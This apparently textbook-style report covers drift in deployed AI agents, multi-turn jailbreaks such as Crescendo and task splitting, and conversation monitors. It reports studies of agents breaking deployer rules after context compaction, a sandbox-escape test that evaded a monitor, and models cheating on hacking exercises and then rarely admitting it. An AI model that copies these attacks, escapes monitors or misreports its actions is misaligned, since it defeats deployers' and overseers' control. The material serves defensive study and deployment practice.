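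OpenAI has since reported progress. It estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable on a set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. OpenAI then reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so the larger figure could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. OpenAI designed all of these tests itself, but they at least measure the weakness directly.

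A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent works for hours, the surrounding software periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow the deployer's rules after compaction. Each agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then worked through a series of harmless tasks, and finally received a request that would break the rule. While the rule was still in view, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs overall, and the rate for the two worst models was 59 per cent.

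The loss of the rule explains the failures well. The rule survived the summary in 18 of the 81 compacted runs, and the agent obeyed it in all of them. In the other 63, the agent broke the rule 40 per cent of the time. Company-specific rules, such as spending limits, were affected much more than general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow without being told. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software preserved, but they rose by 50 percentage points when a user had given the rule during the conversation and by 45 when it came from memory. The refund agent's thirty-day limit would therefore probably survive compaction, but a manager's message about a temporary exception might not.

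Chen used very short summaries, so these rates are probably higher than those of a more cautious system. Summaries limited to 300 words kept the rule 88 per cent of the time, and those limited to 15 words kept it only 23 per cent of the time. Still, this is unusually clear evidence of drift, because the model and the request stay the same and nobody applies any pressure.

The evidence on stored memory is mostly indirect. OpenAI saw cases where a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory can also be a safeguard. In 2026 OpenAI began storing short factual notes about serious warning signs for a limited time, so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations.

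### Experiments on goal drift

In experiments on goal drift, the goal is usually the objective in the agent's system prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a test that several later studies have adapted. They put an agent in charge of a simulated investment fund for 30 rounds of trading and told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent the agent news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though no message told it to change its goal.

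The drift score compares the share of its budget that an agent spends on suitable stocks under pressure with the share it spends without pressure. If an agent spent 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score would be 0.2. The team tested four models in 20 randomised runs each. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A blunter system prompt, which told the agent to ignore the competing aim completely, lowered every model's score. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

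Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with eight models and variants, and only GPT-4o mini, the oldest, drifted noticeably. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds, gave its full history to each of the other models and had them trade for ten more. Some continued in the wrong direction. Others recognised the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to it consistently. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting. But a deployer who switches to a better model partway through a task can't assume that it will correct the old model's drift.

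*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on programming tasks, with 12 requests per session and ten sessions for each condition. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated login check, while comments in the code argued that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in every session. The other two models mostly kept to it. The researchers shuffled the requests between sessions, so harder requests at the end can't explain the trend, though the arguments in the code also accumulated as each session went on. Agents were much more likely to abandon a rule that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported them. Drift can therefore move an agent towards what most people would consider safer conduct while still leaving the deployer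 with a system that doesn't follow its instructions.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tests an agent under more ordinary workplace pressure. The agent, at a fictional Hong Kong investment firm, had to email a quarterly update to clients while a manager complained six times that it was reaching too few people. When the system prompt listed who was eligible, the agent emailed people outside that group in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt described its job only as helping with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15. In the worst run it emailed 220 people, only 14 of them eligible. Under both prompts, the agent searched for ineligible people in every run, even when it decided not to email them. Monitoring only sent emails would have missed this early sign of drift.

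All four experiments apply pressure, so they are imperfect evidence about a change that nobody steers. Behaviour changed much less in the runs without pressure. Voroshilov's agent never widened its audience in ten such runs. In the programming tests, two models broke one rule more often as the session went on, but a second check found no sign that they had planned to, so they may just have failed to carry out the instruction. However, impatient managers and opinionated comments are normal in a workplace. If they move an agent away from its approved behaviour without anyone intending it, the deployer has much the same problem as with drift.

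Longer tasks also fail more often because small error rates add up, as they did over the four steps of a refund. A task with 20 stages that each succeed 99 per cent of the time would succeed about 82 per cent of the time, even if the agent were as good at the end as at the beginning. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes predicting the success rate from short, separate stages and comparing it with the actual rate. Its measure of the difference, the horizon residual, is the logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate. If the 20-stage task succeeded only 65 per cent of the time, the residual would be ln(0.82/0.65) ≈ 0.23. This would show that the separate stages don't account for all the failures, but finding the cause would take further experiments.

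The decline is not always gradual. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These collapses did not become more common as the model approached its text limit, so the limit does not seem to explain them.

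Researchers also lack an agreed way to decide when a changed goal counts as drift. An agent that reorders its priorities because of new information may be doing its job well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several proposed measures but finds no standard one. Until there is one, a deployer can at least write down in advance which changes the agent may make by itself.

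### Separating drift from run-to-run variation

An agent may behave differently in May and June without having changed, because its results can vary between runs of the same task. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises a study of 14 models across more than 500 benchmark runs. The study used twelve metrics in four groups: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with faults and rewording, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. The researchers gave each agent every task five times, and the results varied even though they had set the models, where possible, to always pick the most likely next token.

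They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. If that agent's true success rate is 60 per cent, two runs will have different outcomes 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A team that tests it once before an update and once afterwards will therefore see a change almost half the time, even if the update had no effect.

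The final version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models released up to May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over two years, but reliability improved only a little. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, though they did slightly better on a customer service test. The researchers also corrected their consistency formula, which had made earlier scores too low by giving zero to every task without a unanimous result. The corrected scores are still modest. The study covers only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, so a deployer should measure the variation in its own system.

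Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 200 independent tasks before an update and 200 after it, and the pass rate falls from 90 to 84 per cent. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, a statistician divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. The result is called *z*. With 0.87 as the pass rate for both versions combined,

z = (0.90 − 0.84) / √(0.87 × 0.13 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.8

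If the two versions were equally good, about 7 per cent of such comparisons would show a gap at least this large in either direction. Many researchers treat a result as significant only if that figure is below 5 per cent, which requires a *z* of about 2. The shop therefore has reason for concern, but it hasn't established that the update lowered the pass rate or that it was harmless. With 800 tasks per version and the same pass rates, *z* is about 3.6, and chance would produce such a gap only about 4 times in 10,000. The fall is six percentage points in both cases, but the extra tasks make it easier to distinguish from noise.

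The shop can't get the same assurance by running 20 tasks ten times each. Runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, because an agent that misunderstands a damaged-parcel claim will probably misunderstand it again. If *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1, then *n* results are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the shop's 200 results are worth about 36, and *z* falls to about 0.8. Repeated runs are still useful, because they show how much each task varies by itself. If the shop gives both versions the same tasks, it can also compare them task by task, which stops differences in difficulty from obscuring a change. But it will have learned only about those 20 tasks. In the same way, Voroshilov's 15 runs per condition are good evidence about one firm's mailing and say less about other work.

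### Controls for each source

No single control covers all four sources well.

| Control | Source of drift it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Updates to the model | Changes in everything around the model |
| Regression tests | Updates to the model or its surroundings | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Limited first release | Updates to the model or its surroundings | Slow changes, and harmful behaviour that users like |
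| Live comparison with the baseline | All four | Faults that the baseline already had |
| Context reset | Long conversations and tasks | Rules that the new context leaves out |
| Memory review | Stored memory | Notes that are harmless singly but not together |
| Rollback | Updates to the model or its surroundings | Effects that remain in memory or in open tasks |

A deployer can fix the model version, often called pinning, by requesting one specific version from the developer instead of whichever is newest. The deployer should also record the system prompt, tools, settings and summarising software, since a change to any of them can alter behaviour. In one of Chen's tests, the same model broke rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from another model's. Pinning also delays improvements and lasts only as long as the developer offers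 the old version, so the deployer still has to test updates but has more time to do so.

A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same set of tasks before the switch. The shop might include ordinary claims, claims just outside the policy, reworded versions of both, and some very long conversations. It should decide in advance how large a drop in score would stop the update. After each failure in live use, it can add a new test, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. The shop also needs to update the tasks and their correct answers when circumstances change, because an agent that follows an outdated returns policy will still pass a test written for that policy.

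In a limited first release, the new version handles perhaps 5 per cent of claims while the old one handles the rest. Both handle claims from the same pool of customers in the same week, so an outside change affects them equally. The shop should have staff grade a sample of decisions from each, since customers will rarely complain about a refund they weren't entitled to.

Live comparison continues this grading after the full release. A team that tests for a change every week, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93). To reduce false alarms, it can set a stricter threshold or wait for the change to appear again in new data. Drift during a single task is harder to detect because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes, it builds up from actions that each look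 reasonable. A check at the end may find the problem only after the agent has done most of the work. The paper's approach is to train a second agent to watch for drift and correct it during the task.

Comparison can also help locate the source of drift. If the agent still passes its original tests but makes more mistakes with current customers, the world has probably changed. If it does well in new conversations and badly in long ones, the text accumulated during the conversation is the likely cause. If a copy with an empty memory behaves like the baseline, the shop should look at the stored notes. If that copy fails the original tests in a new conversation, something in the model or its surroundings has changed.

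A context reset ends a long conversation or task and starts a new one with only the necessary information. Compaction is a partial reset, and it can remove the rules along with unnecessary information. Chen found that restoring the rules word for word after each compaction returned violations to zero and used about 47 tokens. The shop can also give the agent's memory notes an expiry date, delete notes that record one-off exceptions, and test the agent with and without the remaining notes.

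Rollback returns the system to an earlier version. The deployer must have kept the whole earlier configuration in working order, and someone must have the authority to order the change. In OpenAI's case, a new system prompt took effect before the full rollback, which suggests preparing a quicker partial measure as well. A rollback does not erase notes that the faulty version stored or the record of tasks it had started. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that the restored model may continue from that record in the same direction, so the shop should restart open tasks and review any notes written since the update.

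### When the baseline was bad

A comparison with the baseline shows only whether behaviour has changed, so an improvement would also set off the alarm. If the airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests has done so since its first day, it has not drifted, and rolling it back would not fix the fault.

Voroshilov's investment firm had a problem of this kind. Its database contained duplicate entries that contradicted each other, so even without pressure from the manager, between one and five people per run, about a tenth of the recipients, had no clear record of eligibility. The experiment counts drift only above this level, so the firm could report no drift while still emailing people it couldn't show it had a right to contact.

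The baseline also covers only what someone measured. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, but they had no release test for it, so they had no earlier score to compare with the new version's. A deployer should therefore check the approved version against outside requirements, such as the law, its own written policy and the judgement of people who know the work, before using it as a standard. If the baseline fails, the deployer has to correct the system and approve a new baseline. Until then, the deployer may need to limit what the agent can do or return the task to staff.

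## Multi-turn manipulation: steering a system by acceptable steps

In multi-turn manipulation, a user deliberately works towards a forbidden result through messages that each look acceptable. This differs from drift, which nobody directs. A turn is one message and the system's reply. The user has a valid login, and a filter that checks each message separately may find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the sequence of messages.

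*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formalises this structure for a user who splits up a task. The user has a forbidden goal *h* and sends requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, which together are enough to achieve *h*, though no single request is. A filter that checks whether each message alone could achieve *h* can therefore classify every message correctly and still miss the attack.

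### Persuasion, splitting and spreading

In gradual persuasion, the user changes what the system will accept during one conversation. A customer whose kettle is two months old might get the refund agent to agree that the shop values loyal customers, then that its thirty-day rule must have exceptions, and then that her case is one. The model's input includes the whole conversation, so its earlier concessions influence its next reply. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that by the time the real request is explicit, the model may have accepted part of the user's framing or written material that makes a refusal less likely. A well-known version is Crescendo, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, which moves from a harmless opening towards the forbidden subject. Safeguards also weaken in long conversations without any pressure, which probably makes gradual persuasion easier.

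Splitting requires no persuasion, because each part is something the system would do for anyone. The refund agent can pay up to £100 on its own, so a customer with a false claim for £280 could submit four claims for £70. With a chatbot, the forbidden result is usually information. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt described an attacker who has a weak model with no safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers them without ever receiving the task itself, and the weak model assembles the answers.

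Spreading puts the parts into separate sessions or accounts, so no single conversation contains the pattern. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. Drafting a cover letter and preparing interview answers are ordinary uses of a chatbot, so only someone who compared many requests could see the fraud.

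A single-message jailbreak differs from all of these because one prompt contains the whole attempt, so a good enough filter can catch it from that prompt alone. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) cites work showing that some multi-turn attacks can be compressed into one prompt. Indirect prompt injection differs because the instruction comes from material the agent reads, and the user may be the victim. A monitor that looks for bad intentions in the user's messages may therefore be good at detecting manipulation but useless against injection.

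### How much more often multi-turn attacks succeed

In November 2025, Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers sent each model 1,024 separate prompts and held 499 conversations across all eight, usually of five to ten turns. They counted a single prompt as successful if the model broke its safety rules, for example by producing harmful content or revealing its system prompt, and a conversation as successful if the attacker achieved the malicious aim set for it.

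| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

The average rose almost fivefold, but some of this increase may come from extra attempts. If an attacker had seven independent tries, each with a 13.1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.869⁷ ≈ 0.63), which is close to the multi-turn average. This explanation fits the individual models less well. The same calculation gives 37 per cent for Phi-4, which failed more often than that, and 69 per cent for Gemma, which failed much less often. Turns in a conversation are not independent,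 and some models evidently withstand repeated attempts better than others.

The scoring is also a weakness. Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, both to write the attacks and to judge whether they had worked. They warn of both false positives and false negatives. The gap is too large for scoring errors alone to explain, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

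Cisco followed this with a test of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2 per cent of the single prompts and 11.2 per cent of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. The corresponding rates were 2.7 and 24.7 per cent for GPT-5.4, and 18.1 and 73.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, 88.3 per cent of the multi-turn attacks succeeded with its reasoning mode off and 43.5 per cent with it on, a change a deployer could make with one setting.

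Three Amazon models, by contrast, failed less often under multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite failed about 34 per cent of the single prompts but only 7.9 per cent of the multi-turn attacks, the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. A model's single-turn score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles a persistent user. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would cover eight of the 15.

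These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2025. The later study counts individual attacks, and an average conversation contains nearly five, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Both studies used deliberately difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. The rates show how models respond to determined attackers, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users succeed.

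Zhang and colleagues show how much attack success rates depend on the rules of the test. They ran five published attack methods on the same 159 harmful requests. One method succeeded against GPT-5 in 81 per cent of cases when it could use up to 50 exchanges and its own judge. Its success rate was 11 per cent with ten exchanges and three AI judges that all had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 24 to 18 per cent.

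*MultiBreak* (2026) makes a closer comparison by starting from the same harmful aims for both single prompts and conversations. A program designed to write effective prompts produced the single ones, so the single-turn attacks were not artificially weak. Conversations still succeeded more often, and success increased with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts had worked least well, extending the attempt to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8 per cent.

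Splitting a question into smaller ones can work even where persuasion mostly fails. Brown and colleagues gave seven models 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models normally refuse. Each attack could call the target model up to twelve times. GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly, 13 per cent under Crescendo and 50.6 per cent under the best splitting method. It answered about half of the smaller questions and refused the rest. Splitting added only a few percentage points against o3-mini, which got 78 per cent when asked directly. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses, but these can't explain GPT-5's rise from 1.3 to 50.6 per cent on the same questions.

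Developers have since released stronger models, and their own tests suggest uneven progress. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. In its tests of jailbreaks for forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol 59 per cent. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, though it gave bad responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the system prompt improved results in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Deployers can easily try adding such instructions, although a persuasive user may still talk the model out of following them.

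### Why adding up risk scores fails

The obvious remedy is to combine the evidence from several messages. Suppose the shop's filter gives each message a score from 0 to 1, intended as the probability that it belongs to an attack, and raises an alarm at 0.8. Five messages that score 0.3 each would all pass. If the shop treats the scores as independent, the probability that at least one message belongs to an attack is

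1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83

and the conversation sets off the alarm. But a customer who sends twenty harmless messages, each scored at 0.1, gets

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.88

and sets it off too. At 0.1 per message, any conversation reaches the alarm level by its sixteenth message.

Raising the alarm level wouldn't help, because the innocent conversation has the higher score, so any level that catches the attack also catches the long chat. The error comes from the assumption of independence. A filter may give all twenty messages 0.1 for the same bad reason, such as a product name that resembles a suspicious word, and the formula then counts one piece of weak evidence twenty times. A better monitor has to assess the combined effect of the messages.

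### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Pramod and colleagues measured how much it helps a monitor to see the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. The monitor is a second AI model that rates each step for suspicion from 1 to 10. Their benchmark includes 582 conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into between three and thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged no more than 10 per cent of the harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78 per cent of the harmful conversations, and one that read everything so far caught 96 per cent.

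The monitor's performance also depends on its instructions. Pramod and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When told to judge the combined intent of the conversation, the monitor scored 0.96 on split tasks but only 0.52 on prompt injection. When told to judge only what the agent was doing, using the same history, it scored 0.95 and 0.99. Judging the agent's actions is therefore the better choice for a deployer who faces both threats.

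Timing is harder. A useful alarm comes after the agent has started to do something harmful and before it has finished. In this test, the intent-based monitor's first alarm fell within that period in only 17 per cent of harmful conversations. The figure was 43 per cent for the action-based version and 50 per cent for the best monitor, which first extracted suspicious passages and then judged them. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early alarm is better than none if the user is an attacker, but acting on it means stopping people on weak evidence.

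Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused to cause harm. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, the action-based monitors still flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of these copies. A deployer might want to know about such users, but the agent had taken no harmful action that needed to be stopped.

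Even a false alarm rate of 10 per cent is high for a busy service. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, then among a million conversations the whole-conversation monitor would catch about 956 of the 1,000 attacks and flag 99,900 innocent conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The deployer can raise the alarm threshold and accept more missed attacks, or use the alarms only to choose conversations for a slower check.

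Rereading the whole conversation also takes more computation. Over twenty equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes 210 messages' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 20), compared with 20 for a filter that reads each message once. Software can reduce this by reusing earlier computation. The extracting monitor needs two model calls for every message from the agent.

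Giving a monitor more of the history is not always enough to catch an attack spread over several steps. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several separate changes to a program. Monitors that only had access to more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious developments caught it. The attacker in this experiment was the agent, but a patient user creates the same difficulty.

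All the conversations in the benchmark are synthetic, and one AI model wrote the agent's side. The users in these conversations did not adapt to the monitor, so a determined attacker would probably evade it more often than they did.

### Detection across sessions and accounts

A conversation monitor can't detect a task that someone has spread over ten conversations. Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety filter, on the separate parts of split tasks. Its AUC was 0.60, a little better than guessing, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised its AUC to 0.76 on split tasks and 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks.

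They then judged users instead of prompts. Keeping a record of each user's latest questions worked when many of them were harmful, but failed when the user asked enough harmless questions in between to push the harmful ones out of the record. Their improved version keeps the 30 most suspicious questions from each user's whole history and gives them to a model that looks for a pattern. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one, so recognising the pattern seems to need a capable model. The method adds fairly little overhead, since it stores a few questions and makes one extra model call for each new one. But users who mixed in enough harmless questions could still drive up the false alarms.

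This defence works only if the provider knows which questions came from the same person. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its guide to AI security, therefore recommends making extra accounts harder to create, for example through identity checks. Where there is no reliable login, it suggests grouping requests by internet address or device. OWASP calculates that a limit of one request a minute would stretch an attack needing 10,000 requests to about a week, but such limits are less useful here because a persuasive customer may need only ten messages.

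OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. It also trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

The refund agent is simpler to protect because its forbidden result is a payment. The shop can have ordinary code check the purchase date before any refund, which blocks a late refund even if the customer has persuaded the model to grant it. A monthly limit per customer would stop the four £70 claims, and a limit per bank card or delivery address would catch many people who use several accounts. OWASP recommends such cumulative limits on agents' actions. They are more dependable than a monitor's judgement, but they only work when there is something to count. When the forbidden result is an explanation that the user assembles elsewhere, the provider has to rely on the model's refusals and on monitoring.

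### The cost to privacy and usefulness

Extending monitoring from single messages to whole conversations, and then to users, improves detection at each step by collecting more data about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and count its false alarms as an ethical problem. Brown and colleagues' defence keeps only 30 questions, but they are the ones that looked worst out of context. An innocent user's questions might concern an illness, a violent partner or a crime novel. Leaking them could do more harm than leaking a much longer but ordinary chat history.

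Identity checks make it harder to use several accounts, but they exclude people with good reasons to remain anonymous. OWASP notes that privacy law may restrict how long an organisation can keep its logs, which makes attacks spread over a longer period harder to detect. A deployer can reduce the intrusion on privacy by deleting records after a fixed period, restricting who may read them, and monitoring across sessions only where the possible harm is severe. A shop that could lose £38 has little reason to keep a year of customers' conversations compared with a provider whose model could help someone make a weapon.

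Caution also makes a system less useful. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a security specialist who asks about software flaws may look more suspicious with every question, because the job involves a series of related questions on a dangerous subject. A service that becomes more restrictive as the record grows becomes less helpful to these users.

### A user who changes the subject innocently

Suppose a father asks a general assistant how to remove limescale from a kettle. He then asks whether the descaler is safe to keep near children, what happens if a toddler swallows some, and which other household products are as dangerous. Each question follows naturally from the last, and he didn't plan the sequence. But the conversation has moved from kettles to poisons in four messages, much as it might if a manipulator were steering it.

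A monitor that measures how far the subject of a conversation has moved would flag a parent who gradually comes to ask for a list of dangerous household products and the signs of poisoning. A monitor that adds up risk scores might flag him too. A better test is to combine the whole exchange into one request and ask whether the system would have granted it. The parent should get a full answer if he asks for everything at once, so the system has no reason to stop him when he asks in steps. A customer who asked at once for a refund outside the thirty-day limit would not get one, and approaching the request gradually doesn't change that. This test follows from the definition of manipulation, which requires a forbidden result as well as a series of acceptable steps.

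The monitor can't always tell from the text alone whether a user is an attacker. A novelist might start with a plot about a poisoning, become curious about the chemistry and end up asking for details that the assistant would refuse to give anyone. She isn't manipulating the system, because she never set out to get those details, but if someone else read the answer, it would be as dangerous as one given to an attacker. The monitor should still block the answer, without treating her as an attacker.

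The assistant should therefore decline that question and carry on with the novel, while her account stays as it was. OWASP similarly advises matching the response to the confidence of the detection and the possible harm, with responses ranging from logging an event to blocking a user. Declining one question does little harm to an innocent person, so a deployer can do it on fairly weak evidence. Suspending their account or reporting them would harm them far more, so it needs better evidence, such as repeated attempts to get the same forbidden result after clear refusals.

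## Unanticipated capabilities: when a system can do more than its safeguards assumed

Anyone who chooses a safeguard makes assumptions about what the system can do. Suppose the shop expects the refund agent to handle only English, so it screens customers' messages with a filter that works only in English. If the agent also understands Welsh, a customer can send it messages in Welsh that the filter would have stopped in English.

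An unanticipated capability is a threat because the system's safeguards were not designed for it, even if the ability is as unremarkable as knowing Welsh. A model that can find flaws in software poses no threat of this kind if its developer planned the safeguards with that ability in mind.

### Where the extra ability comes from

The model could work in Welsh from the start, but the shop missed this because it tested only in English. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do. A tester who words the task poorly, allows too little time or leaves on a safeguard that makes the model refuse may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

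A system can also gain abilities from something the deployer adds. If the agent keeps miscalculating partial refunds, the shop might give it a tool that runs code. The agent can then calculate correctly, but it can also run any other program it writes. The trade association techUK, in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, notes that agents with search or code tools are increasingly useful even for parts of biological design. Giving a system more time or more attempts also makes it more capable, and a deployer may do this without noticing the change.

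The third cause is an update that gives the model a new ability, such as reading text in photographs. Customers send the shop photographs of damaged goods, but its filter checks only typed messages, so after such an update anyone could get instructions past the filter by writing them on paper and photographing the paper beside a broken kettle. The regression tests that catch drift would probably miss this, because they compare the old and new versions only on tasks the shop already had. Even thorough testing before launch covers only the abilities the system has at that point.

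In the early 2020s, researchers debated whether larger models suddenly gained "emergent abilities" that smaller ones showed no sign of. Sceptics argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has ten steps, and the success rate for each step rises from 60 to 95 per cent, the chance of completing the whole task rises from about 0.6 per cent (0.6¹⁰) to 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). The jump matters to a deployer even if the improvement behind it was gradual, because a ten-step intrusion succeeds only if every step does.

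### Can it, will it, may it?

Capability is what a system can do if it tries, with the tools and time it has. Inclination, which researchers often call propensity, is how likely it is to do that in a given situation. Permission can mean either what the software allows or what the organisation has approved. The refund agent can use its code tool to write a program that submits a hundred refunds a minute. It may never have shown any inclination to do so. The software would allow it, because the £100 limit applies to each payment and not to the total, but the shop has never approved it.

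An experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why capability and inclination need to be measured separately. AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it tried to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without triggering an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

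If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16 per cent of all runs in the weakest sandbox ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16). That figure alone would be misleading, because a later model could halve it by refusing more often and still be better at escaping when it tried.

More capable models do not necessarily break rules more often. In July 2026 AISI reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each tested in 475 runs of hacking exercises with set rules. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems outside the exercise. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and they may be too low because the automated monitor could have missed cases. Help Net Security's *AI models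 cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones. AISI thinks the differences come mainly from how developers trained the models. A deployer therefore can't infer from a system's abilities how likely it is to break rules. Asking the system doesn't help much either, because the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

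### One success in 500 tries

Imagine a task at which a system succeeds on 1 per cent of independent tries. A tester who tries it once will probably see a failure and may record that the system can't do it. But the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99 per cent. A deployed system can easily get 500 tries. One user can automate them, or 500 users can make one each. A shop that handles ten thousand refunds a month gets there in a day and a half.

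If a system succeeds at a task 1 per cent of the time, ten tries will reveal the ability only about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). After *n* failures in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is no higher than roughly 3/*n*. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 15 per cent, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

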